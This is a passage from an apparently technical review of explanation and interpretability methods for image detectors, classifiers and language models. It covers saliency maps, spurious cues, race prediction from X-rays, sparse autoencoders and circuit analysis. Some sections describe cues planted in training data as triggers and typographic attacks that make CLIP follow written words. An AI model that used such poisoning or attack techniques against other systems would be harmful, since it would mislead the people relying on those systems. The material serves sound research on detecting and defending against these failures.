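3. Compare every candidate box j with the target t, using s(t, j) = IoU(t, j) × cos(Pₜ, Pⱼ) × Oⱼ. Here P is a list of class probabilities, cos is the cosine of the angle between two lists, and O is the detector's estimate that the box contains any object at all. Detectors that do not calculate O omit it.
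4. Give mask Mᵢ a weight wᵢ equal to the highest similarity among its candidates.
5. Add up the weighted masks to obtain the map, H = Σᵢ wᵢMᵢ.

The three factors are multiplied, so a candidate needs roughly the right position and the right class to score well. If one candidate has factors of 0.8, 0.9 and 0.5 and another has 0.3, 0.9 and 0.9, their similarities are 0.36 and 0.24, and the mask receives the larger value, 0.36, as its weight.

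Suppose that one mask shows both a backpack's straps and the road and has a weight of 0.36, a second shows only the straps (0.30), a third only the road (0.06), and a fourth neither (0). Each region's value is the sum of the weights of the masks that show it, so the straps receive 0.36 + 0.30 = 0.66 and the road 0.36 + 0.06 = 0.42. The road's value is high even though the road hardly matters, so only the differences within a map are informative. Petsiuk and colleagues typically used 5,000 masks, which took about 70 seconds per image for the detector YOLOv3 and 170 seconds for Faster R-CNN.

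The maps often extended beyond the detected box. Maps for skis highlighted the ski poles, and maps for sinks highlighted the tap above the basin, which the annotators had not included in the box. In a test called the pointing game, the brightest point of the D-RISE map lay inside the object's box 97% of the time, compared with 73% for plain gradients. But this test is based on the assumption that a detector relies on the object itself, so a correct map of a detector that recognises sinks by their taps would lose points, as Petsiuk and colleagues acknowledge.

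*DExT* (Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues, 2022) instead uses gradients, which are faster to compute, and produces separate maps for the class and each of the four box coordinates. In one example, a detector mistook a dog for a cat. The map for "cat" contained a long shape like a tail, and the researchers concluded that the detector had wrongly detected a tail on the dog. But the map also marked the striped background along the dog's body. Covering the stripes and rerunning the detector would have been a simple way to test whether they caused the error.

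### What a map of a missed detection can mean

D-RISE also works for an object that the detector did not report. The investigator draws the correct box, gives the correct class a probability of 1 and follows the same steps. Gradient methods can sometimes be used in this situation too. Padmanabhan and colleagues computed gradient maps for a half-trained detector that reported nothing, starting from the candidate that later became a detection. Petsiuk and colleagues therefore go too far when they argue that gradient methods can't explain a missed object because they have no detection to start from.

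In one photograph, a detector missed a backpack, but the D-RISE map highlighted its straps. Petsiuk and colleagues read such a map as a sign that the network recognised the evidence but a later step lost the object. They give the example of non-maximum suppression, which deletes a box that overlaps too much with a higher-scoring one. If the map highlights nothing relevant, they suggest that the network has not learned the necessary features.

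Both readings infer what happened inside the detector from its inputs and outputs, so neither is an internal explanation. Highlighted straps show that some candidate matched the target better when the straps were visible. The box may have fitted better, the class probabilities may have moved towards "backpack", or the detector may have become more confident that the box contained something. The detector may then have dropped the candidate because it scored just below the reporting threshold, or labelled it "handbag". An engineer can check these possibilities without a map by printing the candidates before and after suppression. If even the best candidate was weak before suppression, the evidence was lost inside the network, and the map does not show where.

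An uninformative map is harder to interpret because it can have several causes. On an image 640 pixels wide, each cell of a 16 × 16 grid is 40 pixels wide, which may be larger than the backpack. Using too few masks also leaves the map noisy. If the same detector finds backpacks in other photographs, it has learned the relevant features, but they did not respond strongly enough in this one.

Maps can also obscure what caused a missed detection. In the earlier example, glare lowered detector B's score, but it lowered detector C's score only where contrast was low. Hiding the street lamp would raise the pedestrian's score from 0.36 to 0.90 in both detectors. D-RISE would therefore give the lamp a lower value than its surroundings, but on the usual colour scale the lamp would look much like an irrelevant region. Even an investigator who noticed the lower value could not use it to tell B from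 C, although brightening the image would fix only C.

### A watermark on photographs of horses

Maps are most useful when a model relies on something visible that a person can recognise. *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) describes the best-known example, a classifier that recognised horses partly by a photographer's watermark. Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its master's behaviour.

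*Software for dataset-wide XAI* recreates the analysis and identifies the model as a Fisher vector classifier, an older kind of image classifier, trained on the public dataset PASCAL VOC 2007. Lapuschkin and colleagues grouped the maps for each class by similarity so that they did not have to search for the pattern image by image, and one of the groups revealed the watermark. *Explaining Bayesian Neural Networks* (2021) later found the watermark with a different method, which marked the rider instead of the horse in another photograph.

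Petsiuk and colleagues planted a similar cue in a detector's training images by putting a blue dot at the corner of the box around every fire hydrant. Moving the dot at test time could make the detector report a hydrant where there was only background, and the D-RISE map highlighted the dot. With the dot elsewhere, the detector labelled a real hydrant as a bottle. According to the caption, the dot caused both errors, but according to the text, the hydrant's bottle-like top caused the second. Removing the dot from that image would have shown which explanation was right.

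Models can pick up such cues even when trained without class labels. In *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024) examined PubMedCLIP, a medical version of CLIP, as part of a system for detecting COVID-19 in chest X-rays. They trained a classifier on its embeddings, using 2,597 images from a large collection without COVID-19 cases and 535 from a mixed collection that included them. The classifier's accuracy, averaged over the two classes, was 88.6% overall but 75.2% on the mixed collection alone, where it wrongly flagged 40% of the patients without COVID-19 as positive.

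To find out why, the researchers used a method that divides the similarity of two embeddings among pairs of image regions. In two example pairs of COVID-19 X-rays, much of the similarity came from text printed on both images. The researchers could find this without suspecting the text in advance or knowing which collection an image came from.

They found the same tendency in general-purpose models and tested it by changing the images. CLIP matched garbage trucks partly by a logo in the corner of the photograph. When they inserted a logo into every truck photograph, the accuracy of a classifier built on CLIP fell from 85.0% to 80.5%. Two other models, SimCLR and Barlow Twins, relied on the trucks themselves, but in photographs of fish they responded to the people holding the fish. On a rebalanced set in which every photograph contained a person, accuracy on fish fell from 82.2% to 78.6% for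 SimCLR and from 83.1% to 75.6% for Barlow Twins. The logo test is the stronger evidence because it compares the same photographs with and without the inserted logo.

### Checking that a map depends on the model

A map can look convincing without reflecting what the model learned. An edge detector, which traces outlines without using a model, produces pictures much like saliency maps. Petsiuk and colleagues describe a test from *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, a 2018 paper by Julius Adebayo, Justin Gilmer and others. The test replaces the model's weights with random numbers and recomputes the map. If the map barely changes, it can't explain what the model learned from its training data. Some widely used methods failed the test, but D-RISE passed because its maps became unintelligible.

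Guided backpropagation is one of a family of methods whose maps depend little on the weights in a network's later layers. Yet participants in Padmanabhan and colleagues' user study preferred a version of it, combined with SmoothGrad, to the alternatives. When the researchers compared an untrained detector with a trained one on images of marine debris, the map changed considerably for a chain but less for a small hook. People may prefer such maps because, like the output of an edge detector, they outline objects cleanly.

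### An experiment with hidden cues

Passing the randomisation test is a minimum requirement and doesn't show that a map would alert someone to a false cue. In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether maps would do so, using models they had trained to rely on a false cue. The models estimated a child's stage of development from a hand X-ray, assessed knee X-rays or identified dog breeds.

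The researchers added a cue (a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background) to the training images of one class only. For example, every hand X-ray in the "pre-puberty" class had a tag reading "MGH". To confirm that a model relied on the cue, they added it to images that the model had assigned to other classes and counted how many changed to the cue's class. They called a model "spurious" if more than 85% changed and "normal" if, for every cue and class, fewer than 10% did.

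They then tested three families of explanation:

- Region maps, computed with plain gradients, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation.
- Concept activation, which measures how sensitive a class score is to a concept that the user supplies as a set of example images. The method, TCAV, trains a simple classifier to find the direction in a layer's activations that separates these examples from other images, and measures how the class score changes along it.
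- Training-example rankings based on influence functions. The researchers computed these on a simpler linear model that imitated the network.

The similarity of the region maps was measured with the structural similarity index, which is 1 for identical pictures. As a rule of thumb, values of 0.2 to 0.4 were treated as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. The table shows the results for the tag in the hand X-rays. The "ideal map" marks only the tag.

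| Maps compared | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious model on tagged images, and the ideal map | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Spurious and normal models on untagged images | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Spurious and normal models on tagged images | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| Normal model on tagged images, and the ideal map | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |

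A user who knew about the tag and chose a tagged image would see it highlighted. But the maps often highlighted the tag even when the model did not rely on it (last row), so a highlighted tag is weak evidence that a model uses it. For dog breeds, the gradient maps of the normal model resembled the ideal map more closely (0.76) than those of the spurious model did (0.71). Some of the similarity may come from large blank areas that the maps share, but this would also make the high scores in the first row less impressive.

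The untagged images simulate the situation of a user who doesn't know about the cue. With guided backpropagation, the two models produced very similar maps, so the user would have seen nothing wrong. With the other methods, the maps were only weakly similar, so they could have contained some warning. But in practice the user has no normal model for comparison, and two normal models from different training runs might also produce different maps. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the region maps do not reveal an unknown tag or stripe pattern. For background blur, the methods worked poorly even when the cue was known.

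Concept activation detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them, but not the blur. It also gave fewer false alarms than the region maps. When the researchers tested only medically relevant concepts, such as the wrist and finger joints, they found no significant difference between the spurious and normal models. Training-example rankings had the same limitation, because the user had to choose a test image with a tag and notice that more of the top-ranked training images then had tags too.

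The researchers also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend using a dog-breed classifier. Participants answered on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Only some participants had been warned about possible false cues. The table gives the median answers.

| Explanation shown | Normal model, no warning | Spurious model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Spurious model, warning |
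|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept activation | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only participants who saw concept scores and had been warned rejected the spurious model. SmoothGrad helped somewhat, since even participants without a warning rated the spurious model a point lower than the normal one. But their median rating was 3, so they were undecided about a model that followed the false cue at least 85% of the time.

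### What has improved since

Researchers have since developed better ways to check whether a map is faithful to the model. A common test deletes the pixels or words that a method ranks highest and measures how far the model's score falls. He and colleagues show how this test can mislead. For a model that detects security flaws in program code, deleting the 20% of words that a gradient map ranked highest reduced the score by 72%, but deleting a random 20% reduced it by 88%. The deletions produce inputs unlike anything in the training data, so the score may fall for reasons unrelated to the importance of the deleted words.

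Their alternative leaves the input intact. They gradually train a model to respond to a planted trigger, save copies along the way, and check whether the map covers more of the trigger as the model responds to it more strongly. In one example, the correlation between coverage and response strength was 0.98 for plain gradients and 0.61 for LIME, a masking method. Integrated gradients also did well on complex images, where every method had appeared to fail in deletion tests. The test helps an engineer choose a method, but the tester already knows where the trigger is, so the test does not measure whether someone without that knowledge would discover it.

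Kauffmann and colleagues provide more encouraging evidence about cues that nobody planted, including one that was not an object or a region. They studied a simple system that finds defects in manufactured goods by comparing new images with images of products without defects. Besides mapping which pixels contributed to the output, they calculated the contributions of fine and coarse detail, and found that the system relied partly on very fine detail unrelated to the defects. When they switched to a better resizing method, which removes such detail, the share of defects that the system missed rose from 4% to 26%. Blurring a background also removes fine detail, so calculating these contributions might help reveal reliance on background blur, which Adebayo and colleagues' methods failed to do, but the experiment did not test this.

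### Predicting recorded race from chest X-rays

A map of regions is of little use when a decision depends on fine detail spread across the entire image. This seems to be the case for networks that predict a patient's race from medical images, which Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) studied in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*. They used patients' self-reported race and treated it as a social category, not a biological one. The prediction is not an error, but a diagnostic model could use the same information and make more errors for some groups.

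The performance measure was the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen patient from a group receives a higher score for that group than a randomly chosen patient from outside it. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. The networks reached 0.94 to 0.99 on chest X-rays and still performed well on X-rays from other hospitals. Radiologists generally consider the task impossible.

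The researchers tested several explanations, mostly by checking how well the suspected factor predicts race without the image:

| Suspected basis | AUC from that factor alone |
|---|---|
| Body-mass index | 0.55 |
| Breast density and age (mammograms) | 0.61 |
| Diagnoses | up to 0.61 |
| Age, sex, diagnoses and body build together | 0.65 |

For mammograms, the comparable figure from the images was 0.81. To test the role of bone density, the researchers limited the brightness of the X-rays so that bone no longer stood out, and the AUC stayed at 0.94 to 0.96. They acknowledge that some bone may have remained visible.

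These results show that no single factor is a sufficient explanation, though each could still contribute. When the researchers trained a network on data with equal rates of disease across groups, the AUC was only 0.75, a figure the article lists without discussing. Balancing the data may have removed a useful cue or left fewer images for training.

Saliency maps of networks that predict race from X-rays did not identify a consistent region. When the researchers covered the areas that the maps marked, the AUC fell but remained at 0.67 or higher. Removing any one square of a 3 × 3 grid made little difference, and a single square was usually enough to predict race almost as well as the whole image. Nearly every part of the image therefore contains enough evidence. Networks could also predict race from X-rays filtered so heavily that radiologists could not recognize them as X-rays.

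Burns, Zaiman and colleagues (2023), in *Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray*, investigated whether the information about race lies in the shades of grey instead of the anatomy. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (Sutariya and Petersen, 2026) reports that Burns and colleagues could identify race from a count of the pixels of each shade. Such a count contains no positions, so no region map could represent it. The finding does not explain why the shades differ between groups.

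One possible reason is the way hospitals take the images. Gichoya and colleagues considered this unlikely because their networks also worked at other hospitals and when trained on images from a single machine or site. But neither result rules out a difference in practice that is common to many hospitals. Lotter's *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays* (2024) examined the settings directly. Sutariya and Petersen report that technical factors such as the view position, the direction from which the X-ray is taken, were major contributors. According to the full title of Lotter's paper, mitigating these factors also reduced underdiagnosis bias, the tendency to miss disease more often in some groups. This is the most useful trace so far because hospitals and developers can change these factors, though they may not explain the whole prediction.

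*RadDiff* (2026) concludes that non-biological factors largely drive race prediction from X-rays. It describes in words how the X-rays that a classifier confidently assigned to White patients differ from those it assigned to Asian patients, including how often they appear normal. Because it compares different images, this description suggests possible causes but doesn't show which of them the classifier used.

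It is also uncertain how much diagnostic models use race at all. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* reports that one such model missed disease more often in Black patients and encoded far more information about race than radiologists could read from the images. Sutariya and Petersen point to earlier work in which diagnostic models encoded race about as strongly as a network trained only on everyday photographs. In that work, gaps in accuracy tended to disappear after the researchers accounted for age, sex and disease.

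Their own experiment shows why the two questions need separate tests. They trained networks to diagnose disease, froze them, and measured how well race could be predicted from the embeddings. On X-rays from another hospital, the AUC for race was 0.62. It fell to 0.57 when they hid everything outside the lungs and to 0.59 when they cropped the image to a box around the lungs. Hiding removed more of the information about race, but it barely changed the average gap in diagnostic AUC between racial groups (0.078 before, 0.079 after), while cropping narrowed the gap to 0.068. Hiding also reduced diagnostic AUC from 0.74 to 0.70, which may have offset any benefit. To establish whether a model's diagnoses depend on what it encodes about race, researchers would have to change that information inside the network and see whether the diagnoses change.

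## Internal features and circuits, and whether they account for errors

To change what a network encodes about race, researchers first have to find where that information is encoded. The simplest place to look is a single unit, but one unit often responds to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is that a layer has to represent many more features than it has units, so training spreads each feature over several units and uses each unit for several features.

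### Rewriting a layer's activity as features

Suppose a layer has two units, and the network represents a cat by activity in the direction (0.8, 0.6), a car by (0.8, −0.6) and a fence by (0, 1). The first unit has the value 1.6 for a clearly visible cat or car, so we cannot distinguish the two from that unit alone. The directions are easier to interpret than the units because each corresponds to one kind of object. Researchers call such a direction a feature.

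A sparse autoencoder is a second network that searches for these directions. Researchers train it on activations recorded from the original network, which they leave unchanged. Han, Kim and Kwak (2025), in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, describe a common form:

z = ReLU(W_e(h − b)), ĥ = W_d z + c.

Here h is the layer's activity for one small patch of the image, z is a much longer list of feature activations, and ĥ is the reconstruction of h. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, b and c are learned constants, and each column of the matrix W_d is the direction of one feature. Training minimises the loss

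L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁.

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is λ times the sum of the feature activations, where λ sets how heavily the loss penalises using many features.

In the example, the activity (1.6, 1.2) can be described as a cat with a strength of 2, or as a car with a strength of 2 plus a fence with a strength of 2.4. Both descriptions have zero reconstruction error, but with λ = 0.1 the penalty is 0.2 for the cat and 0.44 for the car and fence. The autoencoder therefore favours the cat, which is wrong if the photograph shows a car behind a fence. The network may make the same mistake, because its later layers receive the same two numbers either way.

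The penalty also makes activations slightly too small (1.95 instead of 2 for the cat). A variant called TopK avoids this by dropping the penalty and keeping only the k largest activations. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) applied TopK autoencoders to every layer of three image models and tested whether people find features easier to understand than units. For each layer, the researchers rated 640 displays, each showing the images and patches that most strongly activated a feature or a unit, without knowing which it was. Sixteen people from outside the field also took part. Both groups found features easier to interpret in every layer, although the middle layers contained many that were hard to describe, such as a feature for the space between two objects.

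Some of the interpretable features would have been hard to guess. One in the first layer responds to an L-shaped corner only if the corner is aligned with the grid of patches into which the model divides the image, and not if the grid splits the corner between patches. The features also give an incomplete account of a layer's activity, because the researchers accepted autoencoders that failed to reproduce up to 15% of its variation. An error could originate in the part that is missing.

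### Why a feature's name can be wrong

Researchers usually name a feature by collecting the images that activate it most, marking the patches where it is active and looking for what they have in common. This involves the same guesswork as describing a cluster of failing images, and the models Han and colleagues studied add a further difficulty.

These models are vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and keep a separate list of numbers for each one. In every layer, a mechanism called attention lets each patch's list take in information from all the others. By the later layers, the list for a patch showing floor may reflect something on the other side of the image.

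Han and colleagues found a feature in CLIP that was most active at a patch of background floor. A heap of spilled pills elsewhere in the image activated it, and it responded only when pills appeared together with a frowning face. They named it "Despair", though someone who looked only at the most active patch might have called it "floor".

Causal Feature Explanation treats a feature's activation at a given patch as the output to be explained and computes a saliency map for it. AttnLRP was the best of the several ways tested to compute the map. It distributes the feature's activation backwards through the layers, including the attention steps, to the image.

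To test the saliency maps, they started with a blank image and inserted patches of the original one by one, measuring after each how much of the feature's activation had returned. They ranked the patches once by the saliency map and once by the feature's own activity, and inserted the highest-ranked patches first. The map's order restored the activation faster in all the layers they tested, but the gain was modest for features that are active at the same place as the thing they represent.

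Han and colleagues inspected the first 100 features in each layer by hand and found that most were not mismatched. Mismatches were rare before layer 9 and most common at layer 22, where they affected about 14% of features. The late layers also contain the most abstract features, such as "knight in armour", which are often the ones investigators most want to name.

Like deletion tests, the insertion test relies on unnatural images. It also identifies the regions that drive a feature, but not what the feature means. A feature labelled "despair" might equally represent "pills near a face". An investigator could check by showing the model pills beside a smiling face, or spilled sweets beside a frowning one. Even if the label is correct, the model's final answer may not depend on the feature.

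### Reconstructing the image at each stage

Feature inversion examines a network's internal activity without naming features. Researchers train an inverse network to reconstruct the input image from a stage's activations, then look at which parts of the image the reconstruction preserves. *Understanding Transformer-Based Vision Models via Modular Feature Inversion* (Rathjens, Reyhanian and colleagues, 2024) applies this to DETR, a detector with four stages. A backbone extracts visual detail, an encoder combines it across the image, a decoder gathers evidence for a set of candidate objects, and a prediction head turns each candidate into a box and a list of class scores.

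For each stage j, they trained a module gⱼ to recover the stage's input xⱼ₋₁ from its output xⱼ by minimising the average of

‖xⱼ₋₁ − gⱼ(xⱼ)‖².

Applying the modules in reverse order, as g₁(g₂(g₃(x₃))), produced a picture from the decoder, the third stage. The modules had 96 million adjustable weights in total, compared with 358 million for a separate inverse network per stage.

The reconstructed images suggest where some errors develop. In one photograph, DETR missed a bicycle, which began to fade in the reconstructions from the backbone and encoder and was gone in those from the decoder. In another, DETR reported a second stop sign that did not exist, and the reconstructions from later stages looked increasingly like a stop sign at that spot. Rathjens and colleagues report that an analysis of 200 randomly chosen detection errors supports both patterns.

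This is useful as a first look, but it depends on someone judging whether a blurred shape still counts as a bicycle. The pattern is also nearly guaranteed at the last stage, because the inverse module receives only boxes and class scores. If DETR's output doesn't include a bicycle, the module has little information to draw one from.

An object may also fade because the inverse network fails to reconstruct it. Detection on the images reconstructed from the backbone's output reached an average precision of only 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. But that output must contain all the image information DETR uses to find objects, because the later stages receive nothing else from the image, so much of the information missing from the reconstructions was still available to the detector.

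The inverse network can also add things that were not in the original image. In one reconstruction, it added a suit to a man wearing a tie. When Rathjens and colleagues replaced the numbers at 20% of the locations in the backbone's or encoder's output with noise, the reconstructions became slightly more blurred but did not show which locations contained noise, because the inverse network had filled them with plausible content.

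Even an accurate reconstruction would not explain why the bicycle faded. Rathjens and colleagues suggest that DETR treats such objects as irrelevant and filters them out as it forms its candidates. Other explanations fit the pictures equally well, such as another object competing for the same candidate, or a bicycle signal too weak from the start. To choose between them, researchers would have to strengthen the signal or remove the competing object inside the network and see whether the bicycle returned.

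### Finding a circuit

To plan such an intervention, researchers need to know which parts of the network pass the signal on. A circuit is a small set of connections between a network's parts that is thought to carry out a particular behaviour. In a transformer, the parts are attention heads, which move information between patches, and processing blocks, which work on each patch separately. Every part reads from a running total and adds its output to it. Researchers can therefore draw the network as a graph in which a connection from u to v represents what u contributed to the total that v reads.

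Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Through Circuits*, adapted a method from language models to search this graph in image models. Their version, Vi-CD, works as follows:

1. Choose a behaviour, such as recognising zebras, and prepare pairs of images. In each pair, x shows the zebra, and in x̃ image-editing software has removed the zebra and filled the gap with plausible background.
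2. Run the network on x, but replace what u contributes to v with its contribution for x̃. If the score for "zebra" changes by less than a set threshold, remove that connection permanently.
3. Repeat this for the other connections, each time keeping the earlier removals.
4. Run the network with only the remaining connections intact and measure how often it still recognises zebras.

At any point in the search, part v receives

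Σᵤ [iᵤᵥ rᵤ(x) + (1 − iᵤᵥ) rᵤ(x̃)],

where rᵤ is the contribution of part u and iᵤᵥ is 1 if the connection is in the circuit and 0 if the search has removed it. Replacing a part's output with an uninformative value is called ablation. The value may come from another image, as here, or it may be zero or an average.

In ViT-B, a medium-sized vision transformer trained to classify photographs, each class's circuit kept almost all of the model's accuracy on that class with fewer than 10% of the connections. These circuits were about a tenth the size of equally accurate ones from EAP-IG, a faster method that uses gradients to estimate how important each connection is. The circuits for two breeds of corgi had more in common with each other than with the circuit for a revolver.

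When Żukowska and colleagues repeated the search with different photographs of the same class, typically 60% to 80% of the connections that appeared in either of two circuits appeared in both. They attribute the differences to redundancy in the network, so a circuit found for zebras may not be the only one.

Two features of the method limit what we can learn about errors from the class circuits. The researchers used only photographs that the model had classified correctly, so no misclassification influenced the search. They also kept the background the same within each pair. A connection that carries only background information therefore has the same value in both runs, so replacing that value changes nothing and the search removes the connection. If the model recognised horses by a watermark in the corner, the connections that carry information about the watermark would be missing from its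 "horse" circuit.

### Circuits made of features

Vi-CD shows which parts are connected but not what information passes between them. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* addresses this by building circuits from sparse autoencoder features. It estimates the importance of a connection from feature u to a feature d in the next layer as

I(u → d) = (∂m/∂d) · (∂d/∂u) · (u − u′),

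where m is the score of the class and u′ is the median activation of u over many images. Suppose u is 3 above its median, d rises by 0.5 for each unit of u, and the score rises by 0.2 for each unit of d. The importance is then 0.2 × 0.5 × 3 = 0.3. The search begins in the last layer with the features that matter most to the score, and moves back one layer at a time to the features that matter most to those it has already chosen.

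For a photograph of a Granny Smith apple, the circuit starts with features for the colour green. A feature for round shapes appears in layer 6 and one for round fruit in layer 8. In layer 9, a feature specific to Granny Smiths combines colour and shape.

The researchers measured how faithful their circuits were with

F = (m(circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(whole model) − m(nothing)),

where "nothing" is a model with every feature set to its median. A score of 100% means that the circuit restores the full class score. The table gives averages over circuits of different sizes and 1,500 random photographs. DINOv2 is an image model trained without labels.

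| Circuit | ViT | DINOv2 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random features | 30.2% | 27.5% | 27.0% |
| Ordinary units, best method | 61.4% | 42.8% | 32.4% |
| Features, best method | 94.1% | 85.1% | 82.3% |

Features clearly make better circuits than units do. But a circuit could restore a high class score even if the links between its features were wrong, so the researchers also ablated the circuit's features in one layer and measured its features in later layers. The later features' activations fell by about 54% on average, compared with 31% to 36% for random circuits. The links therefore reflect real influence, but they do not show how it works, because the method skips the attention heads and processing blocks that produce it.

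### Switching off the route to an error

A circuit is more useful for investigating errors when it contains a feature that should not affect the classification. The ViT circuit for a freight car, for example, had features for containers, wheels and graffiti. Graffiti is common on freight cars in the training photographs, so the model had learned to use it to identify them.

The researchers looked for cues of this kind in seven classes where earlier work had found them. For each class, they identified the misleading feature in the circuit of a single photograph and ablated it. They measured how well the model's scores separated photographs of the real object from photographs that contained only the cue, such as graffiti on a wall. The average AUC rose from 0.854 to 0.904, compared with 0.917 for an existing method that analyses all the training photographs of a class. Overall accuracy barely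 changed, from 0.849 to 0.848.

This is good evidence that the model used the graffiti feature and that a feature found in one photograph matters in others. But the researchers already knew which classes to examine, and a person had to recognise the misleading feature. A higher AUC also does not show how many individual errors disappeared.

Żukowska and colleagues studied a different kind of error in CLIP, which often classifies a photograph by a word written on it. For example, it may classify a picture of a dog with the word "orange" across it as an orange. To find the circuit responsible, they used the photograph with the word as x and the same photograph without it as x̃. The search then kept the connections that carried the word's influence.

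Next they weakened this influence, an intervention known as steering. For each part of the circuit, they calculated a direction v, the average difference between its activity with and without the text. During later runs, they measured how much of v the activity h contained and subtracted some or all of it:

c = ⟨h, v⟩ / ‖v‖², h_new = h − α · max(c, 0) · v.

If h = (3, 2) and v = (1, 0), then c = 3. A strength of α = 1 gives (0, 2), and α = 0.5 gives (1.5, 2). The table shows averages over attacks with different words. Attack success is the share of images that CLIP labeled with the written word.

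| Text on the image | Attack success | Accuracy with text | Accuracy without text |
|---|---|---|---|
| One large word | 39.1% → 2.8% | 34.7% → 50.0% | 57.0% → 55.8% |
| Many small words | 39.4% → 1.6% | 34.7% → 49.1% | 57.1% → 55.7% |
| Words along the border | 39.5% → 3.1% | 34.4% → 45.0% | 57.1% → 49.9% |

The researchers chose the steering strength that reduced attack success by about 90%, which partly explains the sharp fall in the first column of results. The accuracies are more informative. With one large word, steering recovered 15.3 of the 22.3 percentage points of accuracy lost when the text was added. With words along the border, it recovered just under half of the loss and also reduced accuracy on clean images by 7 points. Some photographs that CLIP no longer labelled with the written word must have received another wrong label.

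Steering the same number of connections outside the circuit did not reduce attack success until it had badly damaged the model's general performance. This comparison matters because interfering with a network almost anywhere can suppress an unwanted output. In a second experiment, CLIP had to match photographs to captions, some of which testers had altered by inserting words for dangerous things. It wrongly matched photographs to altered captions in 11.7% of cases. Steering the circuits for three kinds of weapon lowered this rate to between 4.9% and 5.7%, while steering random connections lowered it to about 9%. Roughly 40% of the improvement would therefore have come from steering any set of connections of that size.

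Żukowska and colleagues also say in their introduction that switching off circuits can correct confusions between similar classes, but they give no results for this. Correcting such confusions would be closer to correcting ordinary perception errors, which occur on images that nobody has tampered with.

### Whether circuits reproduce a model's errors

A circuit that preserves a model's accuracy may still say nothing about its mistakes. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, tested this directly by counting how often a circuit gives the same answer as the model, separately for the inputs that the model gets right and those it gets wrong:

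A_ok = P(circuit's answer = model's answer | model is right),

A_err = P(circuit's answer = model's answer | model is wrong).

The circuit's answer counts towards A_err only if it is the same wrong answer the model gave. A correct answer or a different wrong one does not reproduce the error.

The experiments all used language models. In the main task, indirect object identification (IOI), the model has to choose which of two names completes a sentence. For example, if Sara and Courtney go to a hospital and Courtney gives a bone to someone, the right answer is Sara. GPT-2 small, an early language model, chose the wrong name in 884 of 100,000 sentences. A circuit that always chose the right name would agree with GPT-2 small 99.1% of the time without reproducing any of its errors, so an overall agreement score would not reveal this failure.

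In the second task, DOCSTRING, a small model completes the documentation of a Python function by predicting the next argument's name from 14 options. The model was wrong about 35% of the time. For both tasks, Zhang and colleagues tested circuits that other researchers had worked out by hand and circuits from automatic methods. The table shows the results when they replaced everything outside the circuit with average activations.

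| Task | Circuit | Correct answers reproduced | Errors reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | Worked out by hand | 99.5% | 15.2% |
| IOI | ACDC | 97.3% | 11.8% |
| IOI | EAP-IG | 99.1% | 41.7% |
| IOI | Edge Pruning | 98.3% | 11.4% |
| DOCSTRING | Worked out by hand | 77.1% | 35.8% |
| DOCSTRING | EAP-IG | 65.6% | 69.4% |

IOI has only two possible answers, so a circuit that fails to reproduce an error gives the right name. The handmade circuit did this on about 85% of the sentences that the model got wrong, even though it scored 0.956 out of 1 on the usual measure of faithfulness.

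All three automatic methods searched for circuits that match the model's full range of output probabilities, including on sentences it gets wrong. Their objective therefore did not favour the right answer, an advantage that makes their poor results more striking.

Circuits may reproduce errors poorly because errors are too rare to influence the search. Zhang and colleagues tested this with ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions. The language model Gemma was wrong on 38% of the questions used to find the circuit, yet a circuit with 1% of the model's connections reproduced 80.3% of its correct answers and only 54.4% of its errors. On IOI, giving errors half the total weight in an ACDC search raised the share of errors reproduced from 9.3% to 37.0%, but lowered the share of correct answers reproduced from 98.7% to 91.0%.

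Another possibility is that models make errors when two answers have nearly equal scores, so that any small disturbance changes the result. Zhang and colleagues checked this by pairing each error with a correct answer that the model had given by a similar margin. On ARC-Challenge, close scores explained much of the difference between how often some circuits reproduced correct answers and how often they reproduced errors. A circuit that kept 2% of Llama's connections reproduced 80.0% of all correct answers but only 46.7% of the matched ones, compared with 54.9% of errors. On IOI, the handmade circuit still reproduced 94.9% of the matched correct answers but only 14.8% of the matched errors, so close scores don't explain the difference there, and the circuit was missing something.

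The result also depends on the ablation method. When the researchers replaced the omitted activations with those from another sentence instead of an average, the handmade circuit reproduced 40.6% of the errors, but the share of correct answers it reproduced fell to 91.2%. The DOCSTRING circuit from EAP-IG shows that a circuit need not reproduce errors poorly, though it also failed to reproduce about a third of the correct answers.

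### What the circuit for names had left out

Zhang and colleagues looked for what was missing from the handmade IOI circuit by restoring omitted attention heads in small groups and keeping those that reproduced more errors without losing many correct answers. They chose 63 additions from 3,574 candidates, each a head at a particular position in the sentence. On 26,000 new sentences, the extended circuit reproduced 75.1% of the errors, up from 14.2% for the original circuit, while its reproduction of correct answers fell by only 0.4 percentage points. Random extensions with a similar structure reproduced 17% to 41% of the errors. Shifting the original circuit's output towards the wrong name reproduced 20%, with the same loss of correct answers.

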